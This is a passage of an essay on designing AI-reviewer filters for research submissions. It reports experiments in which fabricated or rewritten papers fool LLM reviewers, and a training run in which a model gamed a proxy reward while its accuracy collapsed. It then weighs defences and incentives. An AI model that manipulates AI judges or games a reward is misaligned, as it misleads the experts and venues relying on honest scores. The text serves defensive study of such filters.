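| Elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished, consistent presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

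With every trick, the fabricated papers passed the higher cut-off about as often as real submissions or more often. Those with exaggerated improvements passed about twice as often, at 67 per cent compared with 32 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 submissions were fabrications of this kind, the queue would hold 67 fabricated papers and 288 real ones. Fabrications would make up 19 per cent of the queue but 10 per cent of all submissions, so experts would read fewer of them if they picked from all submissions at random.

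The generator received no feedback from the reviewers, so these figures show how the filter performs before any optimization against it. A generator that could select drafts or learn from the scores might do even better. No human reviewers scored the papers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been fooled by them. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

The last column of the table counts papers for which at least one model's review raised an integrity concern. These concerns often had little effect on the score. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper a passing score in 26 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the trick. o4-mini did so in 50 to 100 per cent of cases, but it raised concerns about too few papers for its figures to mean much.

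Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look explicitly for fabrication in 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The share of papers with a concern rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but so did the share passing the higher cut-off, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best detector was o3, which flagged 82 per cent of the fabricated papers but also 45 per cent of the real ones. When asked to detect fabrication without writing a review, it flagged 98 per cent of the fabricated papers and 84 per cent of the real ones. A venue that rejected every flagged paper would lose far too much honest work.

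### A preference for machine-written text

Language models tend to score their own text higher than text of the same quality by people or other models, a bias called self-preference. An AI-written submission may therefore start with an advantage in triage even if nobody tried to game the filter.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with AI papers on the same topics. DeepSeek models wrote the AI papers, predicting experimental results instead of running the experiments, and a DeepSeek model reviewed both sets. The AI papers won 66 per cent of the comparisons, the human papers won 26 per cent, and the rest were ties. With a cut-off score of 6, 78 per cent of the AI papers passed, compared with 49 per cent of the human ones.

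To check whether the AI papers were better, the researchers asked human annotators to compare the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps. The AI reviewer had given the AI papers in these pairs an average of 6.5 and the human papers 5.68. The annotators preferred the human paper 56.7 per cent of the time and the AI paper 33.3 per cent. Fifteen pairs are too few to prove that the human papers were better, but the result doesn't support the AI reviewer's large preference for the AI papers. The reviewer's largest errors are likely to be in the pairs with the widest gaps, so the annotators would probably disagree with it less over a typical pair.

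The same reviewer had looked sound in an earlier test on human-written papers alone. Its scores correlated at 0.50 with human scores, and it correctly predicted acceptance for 73.7 per cent of a sample that excluded borderline papers. An operator who tested a filter only on human-written papers could therefore miss this bias.

Strict self-preference cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI papers also did better when models from other developers reviewed them. The reviewers may favour a style that many language models share. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model polish human papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 with 40 per cent of the text polished. This gain of 0.25 is almost as large as the average gap of 0.28 between AI and human papers, so style could account for much of the gap.

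The AI papers were shorter than the human ones, used longer words and had a more varied vocabulary. Their length may partly explain the difference in vocabulary, since longer texts repeat more of their words. Human papers tended to score lower when their abstracts had more negative terms, such as those about bias or risk, while AI papers, which framed such topics more positively, tended to score higher.

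A generator does not always score higher when it shares a language model with its judge. The version of CycleResearcher that did so averaged 5.15, the lowest of the three versions. But self-preference may have contributed to the results in *BadScientist*, because OpenAI made the model that wrote the papers and the three that reviewed them.

The LLM-REVal experiment also used the reviewer's feedback to revise papers that scored below 6. The first revision raised the average score of 22 AI papers from 5.79 to 6.09, and after a second revision every AI paper had passed. Human annotators checked 230 criticisms from the original reviews of these 22 papers. They set aside 56 that no change of wording could fix and found improvement on 81 of the other 174. The feedback therefore improved the papers somewhat, but they passed with many of their faults intact. Some may also have passed because their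 new review scores were higher by chance.

### What gaming looks like during training

Developers can track a generator's scores throughout its training. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer legal questions, but rewarded it only for resembling legal writing, using a proxy score that combined the number of citations and legal terms with the answer's length. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

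The researchers also tracked a true reward that had no effect on training. It was +1 for a correct yes-or-no answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Quality in the overoptimization experiments rose before it fell, but the true reward here showed no clear initial rise because nothing in the proxy depended on the answer being right.

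Although the line was flat, the model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent before training to 7.2 per cent afterwards, mostly because it went from answering 90 per cent of the questions to answering 11 per cent. On the ±1 scale, it scored 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 before training and about 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 afterwards. These scores are close because giving no answer scored about as well as guessing. Anyone who monitors a generator should therefore record correct, wrong and missing answers separately.

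The decline also began early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50 to 33 per cent, while the proxy score rose only from −0.35 to −0.09. Testing only once the proxy score looked suspiciously high would have been too late to catch this drop.

The third measure to fail was a separate score that Sahoo and Shenk had designed to detect confident-sounding answers with little content. It depended mainly on length, and training made the answers longer, so this score also reached its maximum and no longer distinguished one answer from another. An assessor meant to check the filter must rely on different evidence from the filter.

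The experiment used one model, one training run and a simple formula instead of an AI reviewer. It also limited answers to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and required the model to put its verdict last, so long answers may have been cut off before the verdict. The results therefore illustrate what to look for in training curves, but they do not show how badly a generator would damage a real triage filter.

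### Scoring with a judge the generator never saw

Drug designers faced this problem before AI reviewers became common. They use generators that propose molecules and a predictor, trained on laboratory measurements, that estimates whether each molecule will act on a chosen protein. In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) split the measurements in half and trained the predictor on one half. They trained two more predictors as controls, one on the same half with a different random starting point and one on the other half. As the generator raised the first predictor's score, the two control scores lagged behind.

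The controls help identify what the generator exploited. If the control trained on the same data disagrees with the target, the generator exploited quirks of one training run. If only the control trained on other data disagrees, the generator exploited quirks of the target's training data. For an AI reviewer, the nearest equivalents to these controls are the same model with a different prompt and a model from another developer.

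A gap between the filter's scores and the held-out judge's can come from the scoring models rather than the generator. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and Avoiding Failures Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, traced such a gap to the predictors and found that better predictors could close it. An operator can check for this by giving the held-out judge the human papers that the filter scores highest. If the judge scores them lower too, part of the gap comes from ordinary noise or bias in the filter.

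The test for a triage filter then has five steps:

1. Save the generator at several points during training, including the start and several early steps. For a system that selects among drafts, use the best of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

2. Have each version write papers on the same list of topics.

3. Score all of the papers with the filter, using fresh reviews, and with a held-out judge. The held-out judge must play no part in the training, selection or feedback. It must not decide when training stops either, because the developer would then be selecting on its scores.

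4. Subtract each judge's average at the start, and divide the change by the gap that the judge normally leaves between good and poor papers. Plot both results against the number of training steps, or against the number of drafts.

5. Give experts a blind sample from the beginning, middle and end of the plot.

Suppose after 200 steps the filter's score has risen by 1.5 times its normal gap, and the held-out judge's score has risen by 0.3 times its own. Only a fifth of the gain has carried over, so most of it is specific to the filter. If the held-out score starts to fall while the filter's score is still rising, the generator is overoptimized by that judge's measure. If both scores rise together, only the experts' scores can show whether the papers are improving.

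The plot needs enough papers at each point to show a change. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 100 papers has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, and the difference between two versions' averages has a margin of about 0.28. A sample of that size is enough to detect the 1.66 points CycleResearcher gained from selection, but could easily miss the 0.24 points it gained from training.

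## Choosing what the filter checks

Most of the AI reviewers tested so far give a submission one overall score. This score can reflect anything, including whether the work is new or important, but authors can raise it by describing the same evidence differently. A filter can instead check specific things that are hard to fake. Even in Yang and colleagues' experiment, rewriting stopped helping after a few rounds when a paper had a concrete gap, such as tests on a single dataset.

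A check is useful when it takes honest authors little work to pass and everyone else a lot. If the filter asks for code, a researcher who ran an experiment already has it and may need only an hour to submit it, while someone who invented the results has to write a program that produces them.

AI tools make every check easier to pass, but some checks stay more informative than others. Once a language model can list real, relevant references in seconds, a good list is no longer evidence that the author was careful. A valid proof, however, still shows that the theorem is true, even if a language model wrote it. The most durable checks are those that only finished work can pass, regardless of who or what did it.

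### Seven checks, from easiest to hardest to fake

The order is approximate and varies between fields. For example, a short proof in a well-studied area may take less effort than a working experiment.

1. **Format.** Software counts pages and looks for required sections. Passing shows that the submitter followed the instructions, which a paper with no content can also do.

2. **Existence of references.** Software looks up each cited work in databases. Passing shows that the works exist, but not that they support the sentences citing them. A program can copy real references from another paper on the topic. Baumann and colleagues think AI may be suitable for finding format errors and invented references, because people can quickly confirm what it finds.

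3. **Agreement of numbers.** Software compares the figures in the abstract, text and tables, and recalculates totals and averages. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, for instance, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported 3.47 is impossible. Passing shows that the paper is consistent. Invented results can be consistent too, if a program makes up the data first and calculates everything else from them.

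4. **Code that runs.** The filter runs the submitted code on a clean machine and compares the output with the paper. Passing shows that this code produces these numbers. But the code could simply print stored numbers, or compare a new method with a deliberately weak rival. Running it on data the submitter has never seen exposes the first trick but not necessarily the second.

5. **A reproduced exploit.** The filter uses a reported software fault to do something the software should prevent.

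6. **A machine-checked proof.** A program confirms every logical step from the axioms to the theorem.

7. **Independent replication.** Another team repeats the study with its own materials. Passing shows that the result does not depend on the first team's equipment, code or honesty. Trivial results also replicate, and submitters can exploit luck. If a false result has a 5 per cent chance of replicating, someone who commissions ten attempts has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success to report. The operator should therefore ask submitters to register each attempt before it starts. Replication is also too slow and expensive for screening thousands of papers.

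### Reproduced exploits as an entry condition

A company that pays for bug reports can refuse to read a report unless its exploit works. This rule is attractive to companies that receive many plausible reports of nonexistent bugs.

Suppose a report describes a way for outsiders to read private files. The filter installs the current version of the software on an isolated machine and hides a file containing a random 128-bit number there. It then runs the reported exploit from outside the machine and passes the report only if the exploit returns that number. Persuasive writing cannot get a report through this check, and the chance of guessing the number is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

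An exploit that passes the filter shows that the fault exists in the set-up tested. The submitter could still cheat by asking for a set-up with the usual protections switched off, so the operator should choose the configuration and decide what access the attacker starts with. Passing also doesn't rule out that the fault is harmless in practice, has already been reported, or was planted by the submitter.

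The condition also rejects some valuable reports. Some faults appear only on rare hardware or after hours of attempts, and a researcher may recognize a dangerous fault without knowing how to exploit it.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

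Lean also lets authors mark an unfinished step with "sorry" or add their own axioms, including the conclusion they want to prove. A filter has to reject proofs that rely on either. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how readers can check a set of results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The release lists twelve main results with the axioms each uses, so a reader can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

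Someone still has to read those statements and the definitions behind them, because the kernel cannot check whether they express the theorem the author meant to prove. Suppose a submitter claims that every solution of an equation has some property, but defines "solution" so narrowly that none exists. The proof passes because a claim about every member of an empty set is always true. The AI formalization leaderboard on the Lean website guards against faulty statements by reviewing new problems before adding them, and only the solutions are checked fully automatically.

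The proof in the paper may also differ from the proof in the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The claim is true, but the written proof factored the expression incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean proof, and Lean accepted it.

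Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in real research too. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

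Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate mathematical prose in every case, though translation often works in practice. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a paper from Meta claiming to formalize 26 textbooks was full of errors, but that experts accepted Anthropic's later formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. A venue can therefore use AI translations, as long as experts check the statements and nobody treats the Lean code as a review of the written proof.

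### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

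Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. They found complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the problems, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this should be fairly easy for one of the most striking results, about where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.

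The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The company also revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues note that the solution to one famous problem also relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed. A filter should record such links and not treat a paper as verified until the results it relies on are verified too.

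Mathematicians have since sorted parts of the collection by hand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only seven noteworthy, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a Lean proof. A filter that required formal verification would therefore have passed at most one of the seven. He is only one reader, but his selection shows how poorly a correctness check can match what an expert wants to read.

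Others have sorted by how likely the proofs are to be right or by how well the papers are written. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries mainly about the proofs without Lean versions and expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted those papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. Rejecting papers for bad writing would be risky here, since a badly written paper may contain a correct proof.

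Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. A separate advisory group of mathematicians has asked companies for formal proofs and for information on how they select problems, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. This information matters most for proofs that no program has checked. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes convincing but false proofs for 2 per cent of the other 3,700. Then 74 of its 374 claimed solutions, about a fifth, are false. A Lean proof is valid regardless of how many other attempts failed.

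### When an error-finder is wrong

Most submissions cannot come with a formal proof, so an operator might have a language model look for errors instead. Baumann and colleagues call the false-positive rates of current systems unacceptably high and cite a figure of up to 35 per cent from a 2025 article by Gibney. They do not specify whether this is the share of sound papers that are wrongly flagged or the share of flags that are wrong, and the two can be very different.

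Suppose 900 of 1,000 submissions are sound and 100 have a serious error. The error-finder catches 70 of those 100, about the same share as Teo and colleagues' system caught of contradictions in main claims. If it also flags 35 per cent of the sound papers, it raises 385 alarms, of which 315 (82 per cent) are false. Rejecting every flagged paper would raise the share of sound papers from 90 to 95 per cent, but it would also discard more than a third of the sound papers. If experts instead spent half an hour checking each alarm, they would need about 193 hours to find the 70 flawed papers.

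If instead 35 per cent of alarms are false, the 70 correct alarms come with about 38 false ones, and the error-finder flags only 4 per cent of the sound papers.

Other studies mostly count errors per criticism, and even a modest error rate can affect many papers. In Kim and colleagues' study, 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong. If an AI reviewer with that error rate makes five criticisms of each paper, and the errors are independent, 53 per cent of papers receive at least one wrong criticism. Most of these wrong criticisms would probably be too minor to justify rejection.

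Jiang and colleagues' best detector flagged 45 per cent of real papers, which is the closest result to a false-positive rate per paper. But it was looking for fabrication, not ordinary mistakes, so none of these studies shows whether the 35 per cent figure has improved. An operator should measure the false-positive rate on past submissions that experts have carefully checked.

Even a real error is not always a reason to reject a paper. According to Quanta Magazine, the company Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing a very long proof in group theory. All were minor and correctable. A filter that rejected any paper with a confirmed error would have rejected all 47. The error-finder should therefore identify the location of each suspected error and the conclusion that depends on it, so a person can judge whether the error matters.

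### Making an AI reviewer less sensitive to framing

Some judgements, such as whether a comparison is fair, are hard to turn into a simple check. An operator who uses an AI reviewer to make these judgements can limit how much the author's descriptions influence the reviewer.

One method is to show the reviewer the evidence before the claims. It first receives only the methods, tables and proofs, and writes down what they support. It then receives the abstract and discussion and lists any claims that go further. In Yang and colleagues' example, a reviewer would see that there were two datasets before reading that they were "complementary". Authors could still influence the reviewer through table captions and descriptions of methods.

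I know of no direct test of whether careful reading protects a filter from manipulation. However, the system by Teo and colleagues reads a paper several times before writing its review, with separate agents for the main text and the appendix, and it was still vulnerable to manipulation, so careful reading alone is not enough.

Fixed questions also leave less room for framing. The operator could ask how many datasets the authors used, whether they tuned the rival methods as carefully as their own, and where the paper says so. A preset formula then turns the answers into a score. But authors can learn to give answers that score well without improving the work. NeurIPS tested an AI assistant for its author checklist in 2024 and found it helpful but gameable, according to Baumann and colleagues.

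A third method is to paraphrase each submission before scoring it, which replaces any wording the author carefully selected. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested this on papers whose abstracts a program had rewritten to raise their scores. Paraphrasing those abstracts again removed part of the gain. An operator would not know which passages to target, so Kaneko also paraphrased one to ten random paragraphs outside the abstract. This helped less, though the effect grew with the number of paragraphs.

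The program had not optimized those other paragraphs, so part of the drop may come from an effect that paraphrasing has on any paper's score. To correct for this, an operator should also paraphrase some ordinary papers and subtract the change in their scores.

Paraphrasing also adds noise to the scores. If it replaced the wording completely, an author who had picked the best of 20 versions would on average gain nothing from the choice, but each score would depend on the paraphrase's wording. Averaging the scores of four independent paraphrases would halve this error, for instance from 0.5 to 0.25 points.

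The bigger weakness is that a faithful paraphrase keeps the author's framing, and framing helped more than polished sentences in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Authors could also paraphrase their own drafts, test them, and keep the framing that still scores well. The operator should repeat the rewriting test with each defence in place and check that the reviewer still separates good papers from poor ones.

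### Work that is hard to check

The main objection to narrow checks is that they favour work that is easy to check over work that is new. A small improvement on a standard dataset comes with code and a number to reproduce, but a new theory may have neither, and a new kind of experiment may need equipment that nobody else owns.

Formal proof has the same problem. The leaderboard on the Lean website favors problems that authors can state mostly with definitions already in Mathlib. A mathematician who invents a new kind of object must first formalize its definition, and experts must then decide whether that definition is the right one.

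A filter's overall pass rate can hide how often it rejects good submissions that are hard to check. Suppose 70 of 100 good submissions are easy to check and 30 are hard, and the filter passes 90 per cent of the easy group but only 10 per cent of the hard one. Its overall pass rate of 66 per cent sounds reasonable, but it rejects 27 of the 30 hard ones. Researchers who notice this have a reason to choose projects that are easier to check.

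Faster formalization will reduce the problem in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and said in November that it could do it in 30 hours. Faster formalization does not help with research that depends on interviews, fieldwork or a new way of looking at a problem.

An operator can reduce the harm by rejecting submissions only when they fail a check that applies to them, and by reserving some of the experts' time for work that no check fits. Experts who can read 170 papers might keep 50 places for such work. Those places would attract people trying to avoid the checks, so an expert should confirm that each submission belongs there. Returning to an overall AI score would not remove the bias either. Baumann and colleagues warn that authors would write to suit the AI reviewer, which would disadvantage unconventional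 research.

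## Setting the cut-off, the feedback and the cost of submitting

After choosing what to check, the operator must decide how high a submission must score, how much to tell submitters about the filter, and how many submissions to accept from each person. Submitters adapt to these rules as they learn them, so a rule that would have worked best on last year's submissions may do badly this year.

### Who games a cut-off

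*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this problem. The designer publishes a rule first, and each applicant then decides whether to change their application, which costs them something.

Suppose passing the filter is worth v dollars to an author, and each extra point costs c dollars, including the value of the author's time. An author whose paper is d points below the cut-off has to spend cd to reach it, which is worthwhile if cd is less than v. Authors therefore game the score if and only if their papers are less than v/c points below the cut-off. If v and c are both $200 and the cut-off is 6, authors whose papers would score between 5 and 6 raise their scores to 6.

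The operator can anticipate this and set the cut-off at 7. Authors will pay to raise a paper to 7 if it would otherwise have scored at least 6, and won't if it would have scored lower, so the same papers pass as if nobody had gamed the filter. But authors whose papers deserved between 6 and 7 now have to spend up to $200 polishing work that was already good enough.

AI rewriting makes c so small that it hardly limits anyone. The single rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested cost about 56 cents a point, so a $200 prize gives a window of about 360 points on a ten-point scale. The limit is then how far rewriting can move a score, which might be about a point.

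If every author gains that point by rewriting, raising the cut-off by one restores the old sorting. If only some authors rewrite, the higher cut-off also rejects good papers from those who didn't, such as a paper that was half a point above the old cut-off and is now half a point short.

The damage is harder to undo if only a random half of authors rewrite their papers. Each score then includes a bonus that is equally likely to be 1 or 0, which adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 unrelated to quality. In the earlier rewording example, where scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, noise of about this size lowered their correlation with quality from 0.50 to 0.45. Changing the cut-off can't remove this noise, because the operator doesn't know which papers received the bonus. To keep passing 17 per cent of papers, the operator must raise the cut-off from 0.95 to about 1.58 points above the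 old average. About 28 per cent of rewritten papers and 6 per cent of the others then pass, although the two groups are equally good.

### Giving a gameable score less weight

An operator who combines several scores can give less weight to those that authors can game. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that an operator who wants accurate estimates should commit to giving such scores less weight than the data will later seem to justify.

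A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that without gaming the score would equal quality exactly. Authors differ in their ability to game it as much as papers differ in quality, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The operator estimates quality by multiplying the score, measured from its average, by a weight w. A higher weight makes gaming more rewarding, so each author's gain is w times their ability. The average squared error of the estimates is then

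(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the information the operator loses by giving the score less weight. The second comes from gaming. Giving the score more weight increases this second term in two ways, because it encourages more gaming and lets that gaming affect the estimate more.

| Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (best response to the gaming it causes) | 0.32 |
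| 1 (treat the score as honest) | 1.00 |

Here, taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. An operator who re-estimates the weight each year will end up at 0.68, the weight that is best given the gaming it causes. Committing to 0.59 does slightly better because authors game less. But this commitment is hard to keep, because once authors have responded to 0.59, the scores are reliable enough to justify a weight of 0.74. If authors expect the operator to raise the weight, they will game more from the start.

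This advantage depends on authors gaming the score less when it carries less weight. If a rewrite costs 25 cents, most authors willing to do one will do it at any weight worth using. The operator should still give the score less weight because of the resulting noise, but promising to reduce the weight further gains little.

### Making real work the better strategy

An operator may also care how authors spend their time. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) models people who divide a fixed amount of effort between activities the evaluator values and activities that only raise the score.

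Suppose an hour spent on a missing experiment adds 0.3 points to a paper's soundness mark and 0.1 to its clarity mark, while an hour of rewording adds 0.5 to clarity alone. If the two marks count equally, rewording adds more to the total (0.5 against 0.4). If soundness counts double, the experiment adds more (0.7 against 0.5). The experiment is the better use of the hour whenever the weight on soundness is more than a third higher than the weight on clarity.

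But AI reviewers also raise soundness marks for rewritten abstracts, as the rewriting tests found. Suppose rewording adds 0.4 to the soundness mark. It then beats the experiment on both marks, so no choice of weights makes the experiment worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if any rule under which higher marks never hurt the submitter can get submitters to divide their effort in a given way, some weighted sum can too. A more complicated formula therefore doesn't help, and the operator has to change the checks instead, for instance by running the submitted code.

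### Lotteries near the cut-off

Under a strict cut-off, a fraction of a point decides the outcome for a paper near the line, while score differences elsewhere have no effect. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, the operator should make the chance of passing rise more gradually with the score, which a partial lottery does. High-scoring papers pass, low-scoring papers fail, and those in a band around the cut-off enter a draw in which a higher score gives a better chance of passing.

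If the chance of passing rises evenly from 0 to 100 per cent over a band of b points, each point is worth v/b to the author, where v is the value of a pass. Gaming is not worthwhile when v/b is less than c, the cost of gaining a point, so the band has to be wider than v/c. In the example where a pass is worth $200 and a point costs $200, a band just over one point wide removes the incentive.

The lottery makes selection somewhat less accurate. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and nobody games, the papers that pass a strict cut-off set to admit 17 per cent average 0.74 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With a lottery over a one-point band, the average is 0.72. If half of the authors raise their scores by one point through gaming, the average under the strict cut-off is 0.67. The lottery therefore yields higher average quality than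 the gamed cut-off, provided it deters gaming.

At 56 cents a point it won't, because the band would have to cover the whole scale. The remaining argument for a lottery is that small score differences mean little. In the example, one point corresponds to only half a standard deviation in quality, and an AI reviewer's scores for the same paper can differ by more than half a point between runs. Chance already decides many cases near a strict cut-off, though nobody discloses it. Since 2021, the Swiss National Science Foundation has used random selection to decide between grant applications that its evaluators cannot separate.

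A lottery is also vulnerable to repeated submission. If each paper in the band has a 30 per cent chance, someone who enters five has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An operator who uses a lottery should therefore limit how many papers one person can enter.

### The dispute over disclosure

Baumann and colleagues want conference organizers to publish the prompts and model versions of their AI tools and explain how they use the tools. Outsiders could then audit the tools and look for biases, which would also help authors trust the tools. Baumann and colleagues note that ICLR used language models in 2026 to screen papers before review, but that conferences rarely make such uses public.

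The obvious objection to publishing the prompt is that every author can then practise against the filter. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* that people can tune paper-writing programs to pass a screening stage once its criteria become predictable. Baumann and colleagues would also require venues to test a system against manipulation before using it, and would bar any system that is trivially easy to game from acceptance decisions. Under their rules, venues should not use a filter that works only while it is secret.

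Judging by Yang and colleagues' small transfer test, keeping the model secret would remove about 40 per cent of the gain from rewriting. But former organizers and their colleagues may know which model a venue uses when a student elsewhere doesn't. If only some authors can practise on the real filter, the scores contain noise that no cut-off removes. Disclosing the model gives everyone the same chance to practise, although authors with weak papers have the most reason to do so.

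An operator can resolve part of the dispute by timing what they disclose. Before submissions open, they publish the criteria, the known error rates and the way to appeal. They keep the exact prompt and model secret until the decisions are out, then publish both. To prove that the prompt hasn't changed, they can publish its cryptographic hash at the start, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. Auditors who agree to confidentiality can examine the prompt earlier. The next round needs a new prompt and preferably a new model. The operator should test them on papers optimized against the old ones, since some of the gains from that optimization will carry over.

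### Limits on attempts and feedback

Operators sometimes hide the score and tell authors only whether they passed. This gives little protection if authors can resubmit as often as they like. In the earlier example, an average paper had a 3 per cent chance of passing with one random wording. An author who submits 20 different wordings has a 44 per cent chance that at least one passes, the same as an author who sees all 20 scores and submits the best. With only two attempts, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, so limiting attempts protects the filter much more than hiding the score.

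The limit on resubmissions has to apply to the work as well as to the account, because an author can open a second account or ask a colleague to resubmit. Software can compare new submissions with old ones and send close matches to a person. The limit also prevents honest authors from quickly correcting a careless first version, and someone who has substantially improved a rejected paper may have to convince the operator that it has changed.

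Detailed comments also help authors to game a filter. Yang and colleagues' program, for instance, gained much more by responding to the reviewers' complaints than by applying a fixed set of edits. An operator who withholds comments can keep authors from learning exactly what this filter penalizes, though they can still get similar comments from a public chatbot.

Honest authors lose more here, because a researcher whose paper fails without explanation can't tell whether it had a serious flaw or the filter misread a table. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, argue that authors must be able to see and contest AI evaluations. In the journal workflow they propose, an AI report comes before human review and makes no recommendation, and the author can write a short response to it. Giving authors the report is safer in this workflow than when a filter is about to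 reject their papers, because they gain less by pleasing the AI.

A filter that rejects papers can give different feedback for different checks. It can report a missing section or a nonexistent reference immediately and allow a correction, because fixing these faults improves the submission. It can withhold the AI reviewer's comments until the decision is final. An author who believes the comments contain a factual error should then be able to appeal to a person, with a limit on appeals so that they don't become another way to make unlimited attempts.

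### Fees, deposits and reputation

Limits on attempts do little to stop people from submitting many different papers in the hope that a few pass by chance. If each submission carries a fee, an author submits only when pv is greater than the fee, where p is the probability of passing and v is the value of a pass. With a prize of $1,000, a paper with a 2 per cent chance is worth $20 to submit, and one with an 80 per cent chance is worth $800. A $50 fee would deter the first submission but not the second, provided both authors judge their chances correctly.

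Fees raise the cost of mass submission most. Shan and colleagues cite a cost of $2.33 for having a language model produce a paper. A thousand such papers would cost $2,330, but a $100 fee on each would raise that to more than $102,000. Fees could also be used to pay reviewers. But they burden researchers without funding, especially those in countries where $100 is a large share of a month's salary. In 2026, the IJCAI-ECAI conference tried to reduce this burden by charging $100 per paper but waiving the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. This protects a student with one paper, unless a supervisor who co-wrote it is also on another submission.

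A refundable deposit is better targeted. Suppose submitters pay $100 and lose it only if an expert confirms that the work is fabricated or nonsensical. An honest author with a 1 per cent risk of a wrong verdict loses an average of $1 per submission, while someone whose submissions fail 90 per cent of the time loses an average of $90. Honest authors still have to find the $100 up front. The operator should give forfeited deposits to someone else, so that nobody can accuse it of rejecting papers for money.

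Reputation rules use an author's record instead of money. Geekweek's *Coraz więcej artykułów naukowych to dzieło AI. Wydawcy wprowadzili nowe reguły* reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time arXiv submitters have needed both an institutional email address and an endorsement from an established author in their field. They don't need another endorsement for later papers in the same category, so the rule keeps out some unqualified newcomers but doesn't slow down authors already admitted. The rule is hardest on researchers who know nobody established in the field, and ICLR found that some of them write excellent papers.

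arXiv also introduced a penalty that established authors have more reason to fear. Authors who submit unchecked AI output can receive a one-year ban, and their later papers must first be accepted by a peer-reviewed journal or conference, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as an invented reference or a chatbot instruction left in the text. A moderator flags the case, a section chair confirms it, and the author can appeal. This high standard protects honest authors but lets through any machine-written paper whose submitter has removed the obvious traces.

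Shan and colleagues suggest going further, with a reputation score that falls for every listed author if a paper turns out to be fraudulent. Senior researchers would have a reason to read what goes out under their names, but a junior co-author with no control over the data would suffer the same penalty.

### Caps on submissions per person

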